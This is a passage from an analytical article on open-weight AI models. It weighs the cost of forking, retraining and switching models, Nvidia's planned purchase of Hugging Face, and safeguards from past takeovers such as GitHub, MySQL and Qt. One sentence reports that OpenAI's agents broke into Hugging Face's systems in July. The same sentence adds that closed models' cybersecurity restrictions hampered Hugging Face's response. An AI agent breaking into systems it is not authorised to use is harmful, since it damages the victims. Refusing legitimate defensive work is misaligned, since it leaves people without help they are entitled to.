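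The count also stops at the first release after each deal, which favors the buyers. Databricks passes because it released DBRX, even though it published nothing comparable for at least the rest of 2024 and 2025. It has owned MosaicML for a little over three years, the longest of any buyer in the table, while Elastic has owned Jina for just over one year.

The difference between purchases and licence-and-hire deals makes sense, because a purchase keeps the people, the training software and the right to publish under one owner. But both labs that chose licence-and-hire deals were short of money for training, which may be why they chose them. A lab in that position might have stopped releasing models under any owner, or even if it had stayed independent. Separating the two explanations would require a healthy lab that made a licence-and-hire deal, or a failing one that a larger company bought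 whole. Reflection could become an example of the first if it made such a deal. It has Nvidia's money and a new model, and in April Laskin said that investors had valued it at $25 billion before their latest investment.

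## Can users carry on a model whose owner stops releasing?

When Oracle lost interest in Sun's software, users could move to LibreOffice or MariaDB, and Terraform's users later got OpenTofu. Some of the licences for Adept's and Poolside's models would allow a similar fork, but users have none to move to because the downloaded weights leave out most of what goes into the next model.

### Why code is easier to continue

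In a fork, a programmer can find the lines that cause a fault and change only those, often within minutes. Hundreds of people can work this way on different parts of the program, and their changes accumulate.

Model weights have no lines of code that people can edit to change how a model behaves. Instead, people train the model on new examples, which shifts many of the weights at once and can cause unintended changes in behaviour. Having the training data helps, but it doesn't make a model as easy to edit as a program. All Things Open explains that data influences a model through patterns, whereas source code gives explicit instructions. Someone who deletes one bad document from the data can't predict exactly what will change.

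Labs also tend to train each new generation of models from random weights, using a revised design and better data. The old weights may contribute little or nothing. Labs mainly carry over the data, the pipeline and their staff's knowledge of what failed last time.

### What outsiders can do with weights alone

Outsiders can still do a lot with such a model, and most of it is cheap. Suppose Marram-1, the hypothetical lab's model, has 8 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1.4 quintillion useful operations an hour, and the table uses a rental price of $3 an hour. The table's costs are estimates for a single successful run and leave out salaries, failed attempts and testing, which often cost more than the chips.

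| Job | Material | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 50 million tokens of examples | About 2 | $5 |
| Continue training | 100 billion tokens of text | 3,300 | $10,000 |
| Merge two fine-tuned versions | The two sets of weights | None, since an ordinary computer will do | Almost nothing |
| Compress to a quarter of the size | The weights and a few sample texts | Under 1 | Under $3 |
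| Distil from a newer model | 500 million tokens of its answers | 17 | $50, plus about $2,200 for the answers |
| Restart from nothing | 15 trillion tokens of text | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

Fine-tuning needs examples of the task done well. A hospital could use a few thousand of its own letters to teach Marram-1 the format it wants. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a Qwen model four times the size of Marram-1 to reason at greater length. They used 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at the price assumed here. But a few thousand examples won't teach a model several years of new medicine. The hospital also can't be sure that fine-tuning has removed a fault, because the training may only have hidden the fault in the cases the hospital tested.

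For broader gaps, outsiders can continue the original training on a large body of new text, as Silo AI's team did when it trained Llama further on Finnish. But a model tends to lose old skills while it learns new ones. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the old training text, but outsiders who have never seen that text must guess at a substitute. Continued training also leaves most of the model's design unchanged, including choices that have since become outdated.

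Merging combines the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. If one hospital has fine-tuned Marram-1 to summarise letters and another has fine-tuned it to read laboratory reports, a merged version may do both. Merging is the closest equivalent to combining two programmers' changes, but it is much less dependable because the two sets of changes can interfere with each other. It generally works only when both versions started from the same model, because otherwise numbers in the same position serve different functions. A merged model can't supply knowledge that neither original had.

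Compression usually means storing each weight less precisely. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, Marram-1 shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop. Outsiders do a lot of this work. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth, a publisher of compressed and ready-to-tune models, as the third-largest source of derived models on the platform. Compression keeps an old model convenient to run, but it doesn't fix the model's faults and, if anything, makes its answers slightly worse.

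In distillation, one model learns from another's answers. Outsiders could use Marram-1 to teach a smaller, cheaper model, but that model would have the same gaps and mistakes. To get something better, they would need a better teacher. The table uses the price of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, which charges $4.40 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Anyone who can use GLM-5.2 as a teacher could also use it directly. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, which would raise the bill for answers to $25,000, and closed labs generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

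### What a restart needs

To make a real successor, outsiders need the training data, the code that prepared it and ran the training, and enough computing power. A university or a group of companies could afford the chips for a model like Marram-1, but those for the largest open models would cost far more. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest release from Chinese labs had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

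However, the same article reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads for which the model's size is known. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would cost about $63,000 in chip time at the rates in the table. For models of that size, money is a smaller obstacle than the missing data and code.

Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can make a restart much cheaper. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, so that the model settles. Anyone who resumes from the finished weights has to make larger adjustments again, which can undo some of what the model learned. With a checkpoint from before the model settled, outsiders can finish the training differently. If Marram had published one from 90% of the way through, they could redo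 the last tenth with newer medical texts for about $150,000, instead of repeating the whole run for $1.5 million.

They would also benefit from the optimizer state, the training program's record of its recent adjustments to each weight. Without it, the program has to rebuild that record, and its first adjustments after resuming may be poor.

The OSI's definition of open-source AI covers much of what users need to carry on a model. Besides publishing the code and parameters, the developer has to list all the public training data and where to find it, as well as any training data that others could get from third parties, even for a fee. OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state only as things a release "might include".

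A model can therefore meet the definition and still be hard to restart. Its developer may describe private medical records in detail without sharing them, so outsiders would have to find similar records. Web pages on the developer's list may also have disappeared. But a successor doesn't need exactly the same data, so close substitutes may be enough.

None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's comparison included the data recipe, so no outsider could restart any of them from what its developer published, even under a permissive licence.

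### Models released whole

Complete releases do exist. In September 2025, a public consortium of two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a national model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. The consortium released the weights, data and training code. Mozilla itself praises the consortium, so Apertus presumably wasn't among the sixteen.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, goes further with its Olmo models. It announced Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, lists training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs among the released materials. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* confirms that others can use these materials to retrain the models from scratch. They can also start from any checkpoint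 and add data from their own field, according to InfoQ (2025).

If Olmo 3 gave wrong drug doses, outsiders could also search its training data for the source of the error, remove it and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* advertises this ability to trace the model back to its data. Users of Marram-1 could only train the model further and hope that the error was gone.

The drawback is weaker performance. Interconnects called the larger Olmo 3 the best base model of its size at release, but Wolfe says it lags behind the top models, and it is much smaller than the largest open-weight models. Ai2's newest complete release, Olmicro (November 30, 2026), is smaller still, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as built for research and experimentation. Someone choosing a model today may have to accept weaker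 performance for a better chance of being able to continue it.

### How fast a frozen model ages

One way to measure ageing is by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. The research group METR measures length by the time a human expert would need. It then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every *d* months for new models, a model that stays frozen for a year falls behind by a factor of

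2^(12/d)

Mozilla reports that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. It estimates that open models lag 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. This ratio confirms that the 5.5-month doubling time is the one for closed models, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74, while a doubling time of 3.9 months would give 2.19.

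For open models, the yearly growth factor is 2^(12/3.9), or about 8.4. If Marram-1 could complete one-hour tasks half the time when it was among the best open models, the best ones a year later would complete tasks of more than eight hours at the same success rate. At the growth rate for closed models, the figure would be only 4.5 hours.

The result is sensitive to *d*. Adding half a month lowers the factor to 6.6, and subtracting half a month raises it to 11.5. The open rate may also be temporary. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months and then pull ahead. That could happen, but the open figure probably includes some one-off catching up. Mozilla also has a cause to promote, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.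 The choice between the two doubling times matters more here than any bias, but both imply that a frozen model falls behind quickly.

Marram-1 itself does not become 8.4 times worse. A hospital that uses it to sort incoming letters, a task that takes a clerk a minute per letter, gets the same results from the same letters a year later. Newer models can do jobs that would take a person much longer, but the hospital has no such jobs for them.

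The model's age may still affect the hospital in two ways. The letters change as doctors prescribe new drugs and clinics revise their forms. Newer models may also do the same work for less money. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Some of that saving comes from cheaper chips and better software for running models, which also benefit Marram-1. The rest comes from small new models that match large old ones, and the hospital can get that part only by switching models.

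### Why not just switch?

Many users may never need a fork, because they can replace one lab's model with another's. MySQL users valued a compatible fork like MariaDB because their records were stored in MySQL and their programs relied on its commands. A language model takes in text and returns text, so replacing it can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file. OpenRouter's customers can choose among hundreds of models this way (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

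Llama is a good test, since Meta released little after April 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models. Llama's share of newly published derived models fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while the share of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 69%. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text that open models handled fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. (The data covers only the ten busiest open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama there.)

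Developers switched to other models rather than wait for outsiders to build a Llama 5. Meta's pause can't have started this shift, because Qwen was already gaining ground in late 2024. Plenty of people also kept using Llama, whose total downloads rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, but the pattern makes sense if new projects choose the newest model while existing ones keep the model that works.

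Users of hosted models can switch even faster. At Vercel, which routes requests to many models, open models' share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin. Vercel's customers had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other companies probably move more slowly.

Even a simple switch needs testing, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 18% said that evaluating or comparing models was a challenge. Public test scores are only a rough guide. *How far behind are open models* found that these scores understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with tests whose questions are private.

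### Where switching is harder

A fine-tuned model is harder to replace because fine-tuning changes one particular set of weights, and those changes can't be carried over to a model with a different design. The hospital would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, which takes little work if it has kept its examples and the tests it used to check the results. If it has kept only the finished weights, it can use the old model to generate new examples, but the new model may then learn the old one's mistakes, so the original examples are worth backing up as carefully as the model.

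Changes to certified products are expensive. In the United States, a company that sells medical software generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the agency has approved a plan for that kind of change in advance. Replacing the underlying model could well count as such a change, and so could adopting an improved version from a fork, so a fork wouldn't spare the company much regulatory work. The company mostly needs the approved version to stay exactly as it is, and a saved copy of open weights provides that even if the owner disappears. It has a problem when it must fix a fault and can't get help from the people who trained the model.

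The third problem is that users can switch only if another lab is still releasing models, though there seem to be plenty. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index, listed 817 open models from 270 organisations in September 2026. A hospital that needs a small model to sort letters could choose among many of these, but it would have to read the licences, because some models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, have their own.

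Users have fewer models to choose from when they need a large one or one that other developers build on. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that a growing share of fine-tuned models in 2025 were based on just five organisations' work, even as many more organisations released models. Qwen alone had more than 170,000 derived models by autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of that year were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, and that only a few American developers, including Nvidia, had trained their own. Meta and Reflection have since added two more.

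If Alibaba alone stopped releasing Qwen, its users could move to another lab's models. But if several of these companies stopped at about the same time, somebody would have to train a successor, and complete releases like Ai2's Olmo would be the best place to start. Ai2 also relies on outside money, however. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia jointly awarded $152 million to a project for open scientific models that Ai2 leads, according to Ai2 (2025). Users who turned to Ai2 because Nvidia had stopped publishing might therefore still depend on work that Nvidia partly funded.

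## What changes if the platform that hosts the weights is bought?

Users can switch easily between labs' models partly because nearly all the open labs, including Ai2, publish on Hugging Face. Buying the platform would not give Nvidia rights in those models or change their licences. But Nvidia would control the site where people find and download them, and some of the software people use to run them.

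### The terms of the deal

Nvidia announced a price of $12,930,300,000 for Hugging Face. The figure looks like a joke about the company's name, which comes from the hugging-face emoji, number 129303 in Unicode. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (secwatch.observer, 2026) summarises the filing Nvidia made with the US securities regulator on September 3, 2026. Hugging Face's shareholders get about $11.9 billion in cash, and up to $1 billion in equity is set aside to keep its employees. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it, and *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 4 that this was still the plan.

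More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, by Nvidia's count. Besides models, it hosts 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Even so, Morningstar's *Nvidia* forecasts that the deal will have no material effect on Nvidia's financial results. Nvidia probably wants the platform more for its influence over developers than for its subscriptions. Several of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own chips. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue.

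### Why neutrality mattered

Competing labs and chip makers all publish on Hugging Face, and they could comfortably because none of them controlled it. Hugging Face's executives told the Financial Times in January 2026 that neutrality was its strength, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’*.

Hugging Face had recently turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion. Nvidia would have owned about 7% and become the largest minority shareholder. The founders reportedly refused in order to keep the platform independent, but within a year they agreed to sell the whole company.

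Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, didn't confirm the earlier offer. He told reporters in September that "the planets aligned" over the summer, and that Nvidia's support would help Hugging Face reach its goal of 100 million users. According to Euronews (2026), he was the one who approached Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

### What the pledge leaves open

In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would support open models "from every model builder" and would keep working with competing clouds and chips. He also wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the platform or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, found all of them except the one about compute in Nvidia's securities filing too.

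Nvidia would plainly break its word if it banned AMD's models or made everyone rent Nvidia chips. But it could support every chip maker without treating them equally, and it could make its own chips the default while keeping them optional. EconoTimes describes a plan in which Hugging Face would stay independent and not favor Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Huang promised neither in his announcement.

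With more than 3 million models on the site, few people look far beyond the top of a list. Nvidia has published over 500 of those models and could move them up by changing how the site ranks search results. It could also make its own cloud service the first option on each model's page. The pledge would allow both changes.

Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that many programs use to load models. When a lab invents a new model design, somebody has to add code for it to Transformers before most people can run the model easily. Eric Hartford, who makes an open model called Dolphin, told Forlini that this makes Hugging Face "the gatekeeper for model releases". Hartford thinks the company has been fair so far but expects Nvidia's ownership to give it a reason to disfavour Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia could do enough damage to AMD just by reviewing its code a month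 late. The reviewers will presumably hold Nvidia shares through the retention scheme. Transformers is under the Apache licence, so outsiders could fork it, but model makers would then have two versions to support.

The pledge contains nothing about prices or storage limits. Hugging Face hosts public models for free and earns money from paid accounts and services for companies. A new owner could lower the free storage limit, just as Broadcom cut back Bitnami's free catalogue, citing hosting costs.

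The pledge also doesn't cover the rules for removing models. Nvidia warns investors in its filing that governments could restrict open models, which would affect the platform. Nvidia also needs the US government's permission to export its most advanced chips, so if officials informally asked Hugging Face to take down Chinese models, Nvidia might give in sooner than an independent company would. But it also has more money and influence to resist such requests, and it has lobbied for open models. According to Gizmodo, Hugging Face itself turned to a Chinese open model after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, because closed models' cybersecurity restrictions hampered its response.

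Usage data could be the most valuable thing the pledge leaves out. Hugging Face can see which accounts download which models, and it stores private repositories where labs may prepare releases. A company that starts downloading weights converted for AMD's chips may be about to buy some, which would be useful information for Nvidia's sales staff. The announcement doesn't restrict Nvidia's use of this data, though privacy law and Hugging Face's contracts with its business customers may prevent some of it.

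The pledge has no minimum term, whereas Oracle's promises about MySQL ran for five years. Users would also have trouble enforcing it, because a blog post is not normally a contract with its readers. Nvidia's shareholders could sue if the statement had been misleading when Nvidia made it, but a later change of policy wouldn't prove that it had been.

*Inside the Suits* proposes to check, a year after the deal closes, whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". This is a good test, but it is stricter than anything Nvidia has agreed to.

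### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on November 12, ten weeks after giving the pledge. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, although it had not intended to bring him back, according to Holt (2026) in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*. Nvidia described the reinstatement as immediate, but EconoTimes reports that he resumed the role on December 1.

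Huang had been a prominent supporter of open models, so his departure cast doubt on Nvidia's strategy. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Delangue reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI in response. Delangue can still speak for an independent company, but if he stays after the sale, he will answer to Nvidia.

Formally, the pledge didn't depend on Huang, because most of it was also in the company's filing. But it is so loosely worded that its effect depends on who interprets it. A chief executive who cared less about open models could keep to its wording and still put Nvidia's products first. Huang's absence showed how suddenly such a person could take over, but it didn't test the pledge, since Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet.

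Independent directors are still investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and have widened the inquiry to cover possible breaches of export controls. On December 4 Nvidia said it could not file its quarterly report on time. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, quotes the company's explanation that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". That finding concerns controls over financial reporting and isn't evidence that Nvidia will break its promises about Hugging Face, but this is still a poor time to ask users to rely on senior managers' word.

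### What regulators are asking

The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt competitors, according to Stan. Reuters reported these questions on October 28, citing two unnamed people. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

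Nvidia has an incentive to favour its own products if it gains more from extra chip sales than it loses on the platform. Suppose Hugging Face made $300 million a year (an invented figure) and lost all of it because users left in protest. A 0.2% increase in Nvidia's annual sales would cover that loss, bringing in about $307 million after direct costs. So the risk of losing the platform's revenue wouldn't deter Nvidia much. A mass departure could also make open models harder to find and use, which would hurt chip sales, and that risk is a stronger deterrent. Mild favouritism therefore seems a more realistic worry than a closed platform.

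The Justice Department's questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have looked at two earlier Nvidia purchases, Run:ai and SchedMD. Run:ai makes software for using AI chips more efficiently, and Nvidia published part of it under the Apache licence in 2025, after the purchase. SchedMD develops the open-source program that schedules jobs on many supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep the program open too, but it has owned SchedMD for only about a year.

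Even so, the department may not try to block the Hugging Face deal. France has its own antitrust investigation of Nvidia, which began before the deal. As of December 5, no authority outside the United States seems to have announced a review of the purchase, though one still could. In 2024, the European Commission reviewed the much smaller Run:ai purchase at Italy's request and approved it without conditions.

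### What Microsoft did with GitHub

Microsoft made similar promises when it agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in June 2018. It said GitHub would operate independently and remain an open platform, where developers could use any programming language or operating system and run their code on any cloud. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions that October. It reasoned that Microsoft would gain little by undermining GitHub's openness, because developers were willing and able to move elsewhere.

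GitHub cut its prices for basic hosting after Microsoft bought it. In January 2019 it made private repositories free for small groups, and in April 2020 it extended this to groups of any size and cut its standard team plan from $9 to $4 per user a month. Microsoft could afford to do this because it had other products to sell to developers, as it had with Xamarin. But in December 2025 GitHub announced a fee for automated jobs that customers ran on their own machines, then postponed it after complaints.

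GitHub also stayed open to Microsoft's competitors, and Google and Amazon still publish code there. But the features it added took business from other companies. In 2019 it launched GitHub Actions, which tests a program automatically whenever it changes. Many open-source projects had used an outside service called Travis CI for this, but within a couple of years Actions had largely replaced it because it was built into the site. Travis CI had also been acquired, and its new owner contributed to the decline by cutting back the free service. GitHub won these users without banning or blocking anyone, and Nvidia could win users for its cloud on Hugging Face in the same way.

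An owner's other businesses can make a platform's moderation decisions look suspect. In March 2021, Microsoft-owned GitHub removed a security researcher's code that demonstrated an attack on Exchange, Microsoft's email server. GitHub explained that criminals were already using the same flaws to break into servers. Some researchers suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft and doubted that it would have done the same for another company's product. GitHub may well have acted in good faith, but it would not have faced this suspicion if it had been independent. A few months later, it revised its policy to allow most security research but kept the power to restrict such code during an active attack.

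Microsoft's promise to keep GitHub independent lasted almost seven years. Nat Friedman, who became GitHub's chief executive after the purchase, left in November 2021. His successor, Thomas Dohmke, announced in August 2025 that he was leaving too. Microsoft didn't replace him and instead made GitHub part of CoreAI, its division that builds AI tools. Microsoft had never said how long GitHub would remain independent, and Nvidia hasn't said how long its own pledge will last.

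### The dispute over Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had built the model behind it and trained it on public code, much of it from GitHub. Programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced open-source code without the credit and notices the licences required. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, stopped using GitHub in 2022 and urged others to do the same.

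Several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI that November. By mid-2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims, including the one about removing copyright notices, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. The judge let them continue with a claim that the companies had breached open-source licences, and the programmers appealed against the dismissal of the copyright-notice claim.

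Microsoft didn't need to own GitHub to get the code used to train Copilot's model. OpenAI had collected code from 54 million public repositories in 2020 to train an earlier version of the model, and anyone else could have done the same. Owning GitHub was more useful for selling Copilot, because Microsoft could offer it directly to millions of programmers.

Nvidia can already download every public model on Hugging Face, so the purchase would not change that access. It would give Nvidia the private records of who uses what, and a place to offer its products to 18 million people. The Copilot dispute also shows that a pledge can leave out the issue that later matters most. Microsoft's 2018 promises about GitHub covered languages, tools and clouds, and hardly anyone thought to ask about training AI on the code.

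### How many projects left GitHub

There is no complete count of the projects that left GitHub. GitLab, its main competitor, reported that project imports rose to about ten times the usual number when the news broke. Kula and colleagues found in a survey that some Linux and BSD developers also moved. But the departures were small compared with GitHub's growth, from about 28 million users when Microsoft agreed to buy it to more than 180 million by late 2025.

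Some projects left GitHub much later and for practical reasons. In November 2025, more than seven years after the deal, the developers of the Zig programming language moved to Codeberg, a site run by a German nonprofit. They complained of unfixed faults in GitHub Actions and of GitHub's focus on AI. An early count of departures would have missed their move.

GitHub's growth doesn't show that users approved of Microsoft, because people also join a site when the people they want to work with already use it. Still, few of the fears people had in 2018 came true in the first few years. If Nvidia behaves like Microsoft, people will still be able to publish and download other labs' models years from now, perhaps at lower prices, while Nvidia's own services become more and more prominent.

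### Why models are harder to move than code

Developers could threaten to leave GitHub because leaving was easy. Anyone who copies a project with Git, the program GitHub is built around, normally gets all its code and change history. If GitHub had shut down without warning, the developers of most active projects could have republished the code from their own computers, though they would have lost bug reports and discussions.

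Hugging Face also uses Git but stores the large files separately. Someone who downloads a model usually gets only the current version of the weights. The file size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 2 bytes each, the hypothetical Marram-1 takes up 16 gigabytes, and the 816-billion-parameter model Meta released in October takes up about 1.6 terabytes.

The table's figures are based on an assumed connection speed of 100 megabits per second and an assumed price of $50 per terabyte sent from a mirror. Some hosts charge much less, and some cloud companies charge more.

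| Files | Size | Time to download one copy | Cost of sending 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical code project | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | $5 |
| Marram-1 | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes | $800 |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | 1.6 terabytes | 36 hours | About $82,000 |

Storing a copy of the weights costs much less than serving them to the public. About 300 models account for roughly half of Hugging Face's downloads. If they averaged 50 gigabytes each, they would take up 15 terabytes. A university could keep that on a handful of hard drives, but it would struggle to pay for millions of people to download the models.

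Many programs also request models by name, and Hugging Face's software downloads them from the company's site unless someone changes a setting. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, programs that used that model broke. A change to the whole platform could affect almost every open model at once.

The European Commission's reasoning about GitHub is therefore weaker here. Labs can easily upload their next model somewhere else, and the largest could pay for their own hosting. But small developers depend on free storage, and users depend on searching and comparing everything in one place. Nvidia could go further than Microsoft could before enough developers and users left to make it reconsider.

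### Where else can people publish?

The nearest equivalent to Hugging Face is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in November 2022. It hosts models and datasets and has its own software for downloading them. Many Chinese labs publish on both sites at the same time, so copies of some of the most popular open models would remain available if Hugging Face restricted them. People in mainland China also need ModelScope in practice because they generally can't reach Hugging Face directly.

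But ModelScope has the same conflict of interest that people fear at Hugging Face under Nvidia. Alibaba, which owns it, makes the Qwen models and sells cloud computing, so it also gains when people choose its products. ModelScope must follow Chinese law, and some Western companies and public bodies won't download software from it. It is also much smaller than Hugging Face, with about 70,000 models in mid-2025. Still, having both sites available gives each owner a reason to treat users fairly.

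The other big technology companies also have sites that can host models. Google owns Kaggle, which hosts them alongside its data science competitions. GitHub suits small models, but it rejects files over 100 megabytes in an ordinary repository and limits each file attached to a release to 2 gigabytes. Marram-1 would need at least eight release files.

Weights can be distributed without the platform, but no independent method replaces everything it does. The French lab Mistral released its first model in 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it on to others. Because users share the cost of sending large files, this could greatly reduce the $82,000 in the table. It works well for a new model that many people want, but an old model becomes hard to download once people stop sharing it. Torrents also lack a central search page, discussions and moderators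 to remove infected files.

In China, volunteers run hf-mirror.com, which lets people download Hugging Face's models by changing one setting in Hugging Face's software. But the mirror mainly passes on files from Hugging Face. If Nvidia deleted a model or blocked the mirror, the volunteers could supply only the files they had already stored. A lab that wants reliable protection has to upload its models to a second site while the first is still working, and tell its users where to find them.

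## Which safeguards have held after a sale?

Mirrors protect models that already exist, but users who want a say in what a new owner publishes next need a promise from the owner and a way to enforce it. Almost nobody could enforce Oracle's promises about MySQL. The owners of Qt, a toolkit for building programs with windows and buttons, signed a contract that a foundation can enforce in court. Other projects have put their code or copyrights where no buyer can acquire them.

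### What Oracle promised about MySQL

The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation of Oracle's purchase of Sun in September 2009, mainly because of MySQL. On December 14, soon after a hearing, Oracle published ten pledges. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5529* (2010), the decision that approved the purchase, reprints all ten. Some concern storage engines, the components that read and write a database's files. MySQL lets other companies supply these engines.

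| Subject | What Oracle promised | Did it bind Oracle legally? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage engines (three pledges) | To keep the interface for outside engines open, not to insist that their makers use the GPL, and to extend existing licences up to December 2014 | Yes, towards companies that already had contracts |
| New versions | To publish them under the GPL, and to improve the free edition whenever it improved the paid one | No |
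| Research and development | To spend more than $24 million a year, Sun's last annual figure, for three years | No |
| Advisory boards (two pledges) | To set up one for customers and one for makers of storage engines | No |
| Support (three pledges) | To keep the manual free, to sell licences without compulsory support, and to let customers renew support for one year or several | No |

Unless a pledge had its own date, it ran until the fifth anniversary of the purchase, in January 2015.

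When the Commission finds that a merger would harm competition, it normally demands formal commitments and a way to monitor them. In its decision, it called commitments without monitoring "mere declarations of intention". It nevertheless counted Oracle's informal pledges as evidence of how Oracle would behave, and concluded partly on that evidence that the purchase would do no serious harm. This reasoning is close to circular, because the Commission relied on informal promises in deciding that it did not need to demand binding ones.

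The Commission expected Oracle to keep its word on MySQL to protect its reputation. Oracle was also acquiring Java, OpenSolaris and OpenOffice, and would need the trust of open-source developers, who would go elsewhere if it broke its pledges. Less than seven months after the decision, Oracle closed OpenSolaris. This broke no pledge, because Oracle had promised nothing about Solaris, but it showed that Oracle was willing to lose more of developers' trust than the Commission had assumed.

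The Commission also warned that it might revoke its approval if Oracle ignored the pledges. But that would have meant reopening a $7.4 billion merger after the two companies had combined, which seems unlikely over a missing advisory board.

### Did Oracle keep its word?

Oracle kept its most important pledge, releasing major new versions of MySQL under the GPL in 2010 and 2013. The closed extensions it began selling in 2011 did not break the pledge, which required Oracle to improve both editions but not to keep them equal. The day before Oracle announced its ten pledges, Michael Widenius complained that it had not promised to leave out closed-source parts, and the pledges did not include that promise.

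The spending pledge was harder to check, because Oracle's accounts don't show MySQL's research budget separately.

About two years later, 451 Research questioned whether the pledges had mattered much. Oracle had invested in InnoDB, its own storage engine for MySQL, which arguably made its promises about other companies' engines less relevant. Those were the only legally binding promises. Widenius appealed against the approval, mainly over the pledges, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal*, but the approval stood.

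Oracle released the next major version of MySQL under the GPL in October 2015, nine months after its pledges expired and it was free to stop. The Commission had argued that five years would give PostgreSQL and perhaps MySQL's forks enough time to become stronger competitors, and PostgreSQL did. Even if Oracle had renewed the five-year term, the pledges couldn't have prevented the 2025 layoffs, because the spending pledge covered only three years.

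### The Qt contract

Corbet (2009) warned in *Some thoughts on MySQL and Oracle*, during the dispute over Oracle's purchase of Sun, that users of corporate open-source software should not count on any promise outside a signed agreement with the owner. The volunteers of KDE, who make a free desktop for Linux, already had such an agreement. They had built their programs on Qt, which belonged to the Norwegian company Trolltech. In 1998 KDE and Trolltech set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation to keep Qt available as free software. Each side appoints two board members, and KDE's votes decide ties, according to KDE.

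Under the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), the latest version, the foundation already holds an irrevocable licence to publish Qt under the permissive BSD licence. It has agreed not to use that right unless one of these things happens:

- Twelve months pass without an important free release.
- Twelve months pass after a paid version comes out with no free equivalent.
- Twelve months pass after the company publishes new code for Qt without putting it under a free licence.
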